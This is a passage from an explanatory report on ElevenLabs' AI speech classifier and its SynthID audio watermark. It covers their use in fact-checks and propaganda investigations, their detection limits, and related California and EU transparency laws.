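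The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 for the false caller ID. In June 2025, a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). That November, a federal judge ordered him to pay three voters $7,500 each and banned him from similar conduct nationwide, but he told reporters he would not pay and has also refused to pay the FCC's fine, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

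## How has the classifier been used and supplemented since?

Since the robocall, investigators and fact-checkers have kept using the classifier, usually alongside other evidence. In June 2026 ElevenLabs began adding an inaudible watermark to its audio. It also introduced the Audio Detector, a tool that looks for the watermark first and runs the classifier only if it finds none.

### Propaganda videos and a fake witness

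In November 2024 the security company Recorded Future linked ElevenLabs to a Russian propaganda campaign. Recorded Future's *"Operation Undercut" Shows Multifaceted Nature of SDA's Influence Operations* (2024) describes more than 500 social media accounts, active since at least December 2023 and used mainly to weaken Western support for Ukraine. Recorded Future attributed them to the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company, and found that they drew very little engagement. In a sample of 400 accounts, its analysts counted 1,190 videos with 233 unique transcripts, an average of about five videos per transcript. Many of the videos had AI voiceovers, in six languages. Others had human narrators, whose English typically had a Russian accent.

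There is little published evidence of ElevenLabs' part in this. Recorded Future wrote that the operators were "likely" using several commercial voice services, including ElevenLabs, and linked to the classifier's page at that point. The link suggests that the analysts ran clips through the tool, but they don't give the number of clips or the scores, so a reader can't tell whether it flagged most of the 233 scripts or only two or three. Their list of key findings changes "likely" to "very likely" without adding evidence.

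Still, a first-party detector suited the analysts' question, because they already believed that many of the voices were synthetic and wanted to know whose software had made them. Low scores on some videos would not have counted against the finding, since the campaign also used human narrators and probably other companies' voices.

A fact-check from February 2026 documents its evidence much better. Tuquero and Briceño (2026), in *This isn't 'newly leaked' audio from an Epstein victim about the Clintons*, examined a viral clip for PolitiFact. Social media users were sharing it as testimony against Bill and Hillary Clinton from a victim of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The classifier's answer was that ElevenLabs had "very likely" generated the audio. The article gives no percentage, but it does give the results of the other checks:

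- Four of the five models that the reporters ran on DeepFake-O-Meter rated the clip as probably AI-generated.
- V.S. Subrahmanian and Marco Postiglione of Northwestern University ran 83 detection algorithms, and 67 of them leaned towards fake.
- Siwei Lyu found a 13-second stretch with no audible breath, and sentences that ended in abrupt silence.
- Hafiz Malik of the University of Michigan–Dearborn doubted that a person would speak for two minutes at one speed without a pause.

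The reporters also traced the audio to The People's Voice, a frequent source of misinformation, and found no verified reports of the allegations. Their verdict would have stood without the classifier, but only the classifier identified a likely generator. Because 16 of the algorithms did not lean towards fake, a reporter using a single general detector could easily have reached the wrong answer.

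Low scores are easier to misuse. After the false rumour about the Biden–Harris call, Resemble AI tested the recording with its own general detector and then with ElevenLabs' classifier, and it presented the second result as further evidence that the call was authentic. But a low score was evidence only against the rumour's claim that ElevenLabs' software had made the call, and it was weak evidence, because a copy of the fake robocall had scored only 2%.

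ElevenLabs continues to promote the classifier to journalists. In *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026), a statement published in July and updated in October, the company promised to train members of Comprova, a coalition of 42 Brazilian media organisations, to use the classifier and other detection tools. Brazil was due to vote in October. By then, according to the company's help pages, the classifier covered only older text-to-speech models, and Eleven v4 had just come out. The company also publishes no accuracy figures for Portuguese. A Brazilian reporter could therefore have ruled out very little from a low score, unless the training also covered the watermark.

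### Detecting other companies' voices

When ElevenLabs launched the classifier, it hoped to extend the tool to other companies' audio. Its website later claimed the tool could already do this. By April 2024 the company had removed the claim, and NPR reported that independent research had shown poor results. NPR did not name the research, but it interviewed Sarah Barrington, so it may well have meant the Berkeley team's 2023 paper.

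ElevenLabs also announced a collaboration with Loccus, which develops voice authentication systems. The two companies planned to give users and businesses tools for detecting synthetic speech, and invited other AI labs and academics to join. The announcement included no product, deadline or test result.

In July 2024 ElevenLabs began helping Reality Defender's general detector recognise ElevenLabs voices. Reality Defender sells deepfake detection to governments and businesses, and the deal gave it access to ElevenLabs' data and models, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startup Tied to Fake Biden Robocall Aims to Combat Misuse* (2024). In *Expanding Audio Detection with ElevenLabs*, Reality Defender's co-founder, Shahriyari, promised clients "even higher accuracy" but gave no figures. ElevenLabs still listed the partnership among its election safeguards in 2026.

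*A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection* (Huang, Mao and Qian, December 2025) shows why such access is valuable. The researchers generated 2,500 English and 2,500 Chinese clips with each of nine commercial voice services, including ElevenLabs, and counted how many of these fakes various general detectors caught. Another team built two of the detectors in the table and trained them on 74,000 hours of audio. Huang and colleagues trained the other two on 12,000 hours, weighted so that no single generator or collection dominated.

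| Detector | ElevenLabs English clips caught | ElevenLabs Chinese clips caught |
|---|---|---|
| Other team, 1 billion parameters | 38.76% | 96.80% |
| Other team, 2 billion parameters | 63.97% | 99.84% |
| Huang and colleagues, 300 million parameters | 89.96% | 94.28% |
| Huang and colleagues, 1 billion parameters | 82.60% | 90.00% |

The 2-billion-parameter detector (parameters are the adjustable numbers in a neural network) missed more than a third of the English clips and almost none of the Chinese ones. The same detector caught 99.12% of Google's English clips, so English alone does not explain the misses. Huang and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in the languages themselves or in vocoder traces that differ between languages. The choice of voices may also have mattered, because they used only ten from ElevenLabs and 274 from Google.

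The figures in the table cover only fakes, so a detector that labelled everything fake would score 100%. The improvement is unlikely to have come with more false alarms on real speech, though, because Huang and colleagues' detectors also had lower average error rates on eight public test sets that included real recordings.

Their training experiments are also relevant to the Reality Defender deal. Detectors trained on 40,000 fake clips did better overall when the clips came from 16 generators than when they all came from one. Adding a new generator to the training data helped more than adding clips from one already included. For a general detector, then, a few thousand clips from ElevenLabs' latest model are probably more useful than a large archive of older speech.

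Access to one company's models does not cover speech generated by other companies' models. In a survey of the field, *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, King (2026) calls speech from a previously unseen kind of generator a fundamental problem for detectors. King, a professor of speech processing at the University of Edinburgh, adds that every detector will label some genuine speech as fake.

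### The SynthID watermark

ElevenLabs decided to stop relying on accidental traces to identify its own audio. *As AI voices get harder to spot, ElevenLabs adopts Google's SynthID* (Sood, 2026) reported on 26 June 2026 that the company was adopting SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind. ElevenLabs' software now hides a pattern of sound in each clip it generates, at frequencies that the rest of the audio masks.

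The classifier relies on accidental flaws in generated speech, which can disappear whenever ElevenLabs improves its voices. A watermark is added deliberately, so a new model's audio can carry it from the first day, however natural it sounds. Real recordings are unlikely to contain the pattern, which should also make false alarms rarer. But a watermark works only if the generator's maker adds it and the pattern survives. If someone removes it, the detector can't distinguish the clip from one that never had a watermark.

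Fletcher wrote in the company's announcement, *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID*, that the watermark survives trimming, compression, speed changes and conversion to another file type, and that nobody can copy it onto audio that ElevenLabs did not generate. A forger who could copy it might discredit a genuine recording by adding it. The announcement reports a "high detection rate with a low false positive rate" but gives no numbers, so nobody can compare the watermark with the classifier's published precision and recall. Fletcher does not list phone transmission among the changes the watermark survives. A watermarked robocall would be detectable only if enough of the watermark's pattern lay within a phone line's narrow frequency range.

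ElevenLabs introduced the watermark by subscription plan and product, not by voice model. It started with all text-to-speech from free users and a few paid features. It then planned to add every subscription tier during July 2026, along with music, sound effects and dubbing. Other companies' models available through ElevenLabs generally produce audio without the watermark.

The order suited paying customers but did little at first to prevent impersonation. ElevenLabs had restricted voice cloning to paid plans in 2023, and the maker of the fake Biden call paid $1. If that restriction still applied in June 2026, the first phase mainly covered people who could use only ready-made voices.

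Anyone with a free ElevenLabs account can use the Audio Detector to check a clip for the watermark. The classifier is still available without an account, but it does not detect the watermark, so it gives only the old statistical estimate even for watermarked clips.

| | AI Speech Classifier | Audio Detector |
|---|---|---|
| What it looks for | Accidental traces of the generator | The watermark, then accidental traces |
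| Which ElevenLabs audio it covers | Speech from older models | Watermarked audio, plus speech from older models |
| Account needed | No | Yes, but a free one is enough |
| Reads other companies' watermarks | No | No |

ElevenLabs explains in its documentation that the Audio Detector gives a positive result if either the watermark check or the classifier is positive. This catches more clips than the watermark check alone, but it also includes the classifier's false alarms. A reporter who gets a positive result should therefore find out which check produced it.

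Several companies use SynthID watermarks, but each company's marks need that company's detector. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* explains that Google's AI assistant, Gemini, can check for SynthID in content from Google's own models. Google's tools cannot yet detect the marks in ElevenLabs audio, according to ElevenLabs' *How can I check whether a piece of audio was generated by ElevenLabs?*. Another ElevenLabs help page states that the Audio Detector cannot read SynthID marks from Google, NVIDIA or OpenAI. Someone with a clip of unknown origin would have to try several tools, and even if none found a watermark, the clip could still have come from a generator that doesn't add one.

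### ElevenLabs' other safeguards in 2026

ElevenLabs now does more to stop unauthorised clones before anyone can use them. In its elections statement, the company describes No Go Voices, which screens uploaded samples and is meant to block clones of politicians, candidates, celebrities and other well-known people. A second check, Voice CAPTCHA, has the user read out a newly generated script and compares that live recording with the uploaded sample. The company had suggested a similar check after the 4chan clips in January 2023, without committing to it.

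The first of these checks could have stopped the Biden clone, if it had existed and worked, and the second also protects people who are not famous. ElevenLabs also automatically moderates scams and hate speech, acts against users who break its rules, and traces clips to accounts. It doesn't publish how often any of these measures fail, or specify whether every type of clone requires the live recording. The classifier and the Audio Detector come last in its list of safeguards but are the only ones an outsider can use.

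### Legal duties to provide a detector

ElevenLabs released the classifier voluntarily, but California now requires large AI companies to offer something similar. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the state's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, in September 2024. The act was originally due to take effect on 1 January 2026 (California Business and Professions Code, *California AI Transparency Act*, 2024), but an amendment, AB 853, postponed it to 2 August 2026 (Zafar, *California's AI Transparency Act Explained*, 2026). The first requirements took effect that day. The duties for images, video and audio include visible labels, machine-readable labels and "publicly accessible and effective detection tools" (Morgan Lewis, *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative*, 2026).

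The Act applies to companies whose generative AI system is publicly accessible in California and has more than a million monthly visitors or users, according to the legal blog Data Protection Report. ElevenLabs very probably qualifies. It claimed over a million registered users in June 2023, although that figure doesn't show how many people used it each month.

The classifier meets two of the conditions because it is free and open to everyone. Its effectiveness is doubtful because, by the company's own account, it misses one in five unmodified clips and works only on audio from older models. The Audio Detector is a stronger candidate, but it requires an account, and a court or regulator might have to decide whether that counts as publicly accessible. ElevenLabs can point to the open classifier and the more capable Audio Detector together.

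Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, this duty covers companies that put AI systems on the EU market under their own name, wherever they are based. It therefore applies to ElevenLabs for the voice generators it offers there. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) maps these duties to the Commission's guidelines of 20 July 2026 and to a code of practice on AI-generated content.

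The watermark could in principle satisfy the marking requirement, which the classifier cannot do because it adds nothing to the audio. Fletcher mentioned the growing number of such laws when announcing the watermark. The timing also fits the laws' dates, as ElevenLabs began watermarking about five weeks before California's start date. EU lawmakers had given systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking and detection rules, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*.

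Another EU deadline, 2 February 2027, concerns the interoperability of watermark detection. If interoperability means that other companies' tools must be able to read a provider's watermark, ElevenLabs still had to make this possible in November 2026, when its documentation stated that no other platform could detect its watermarks.
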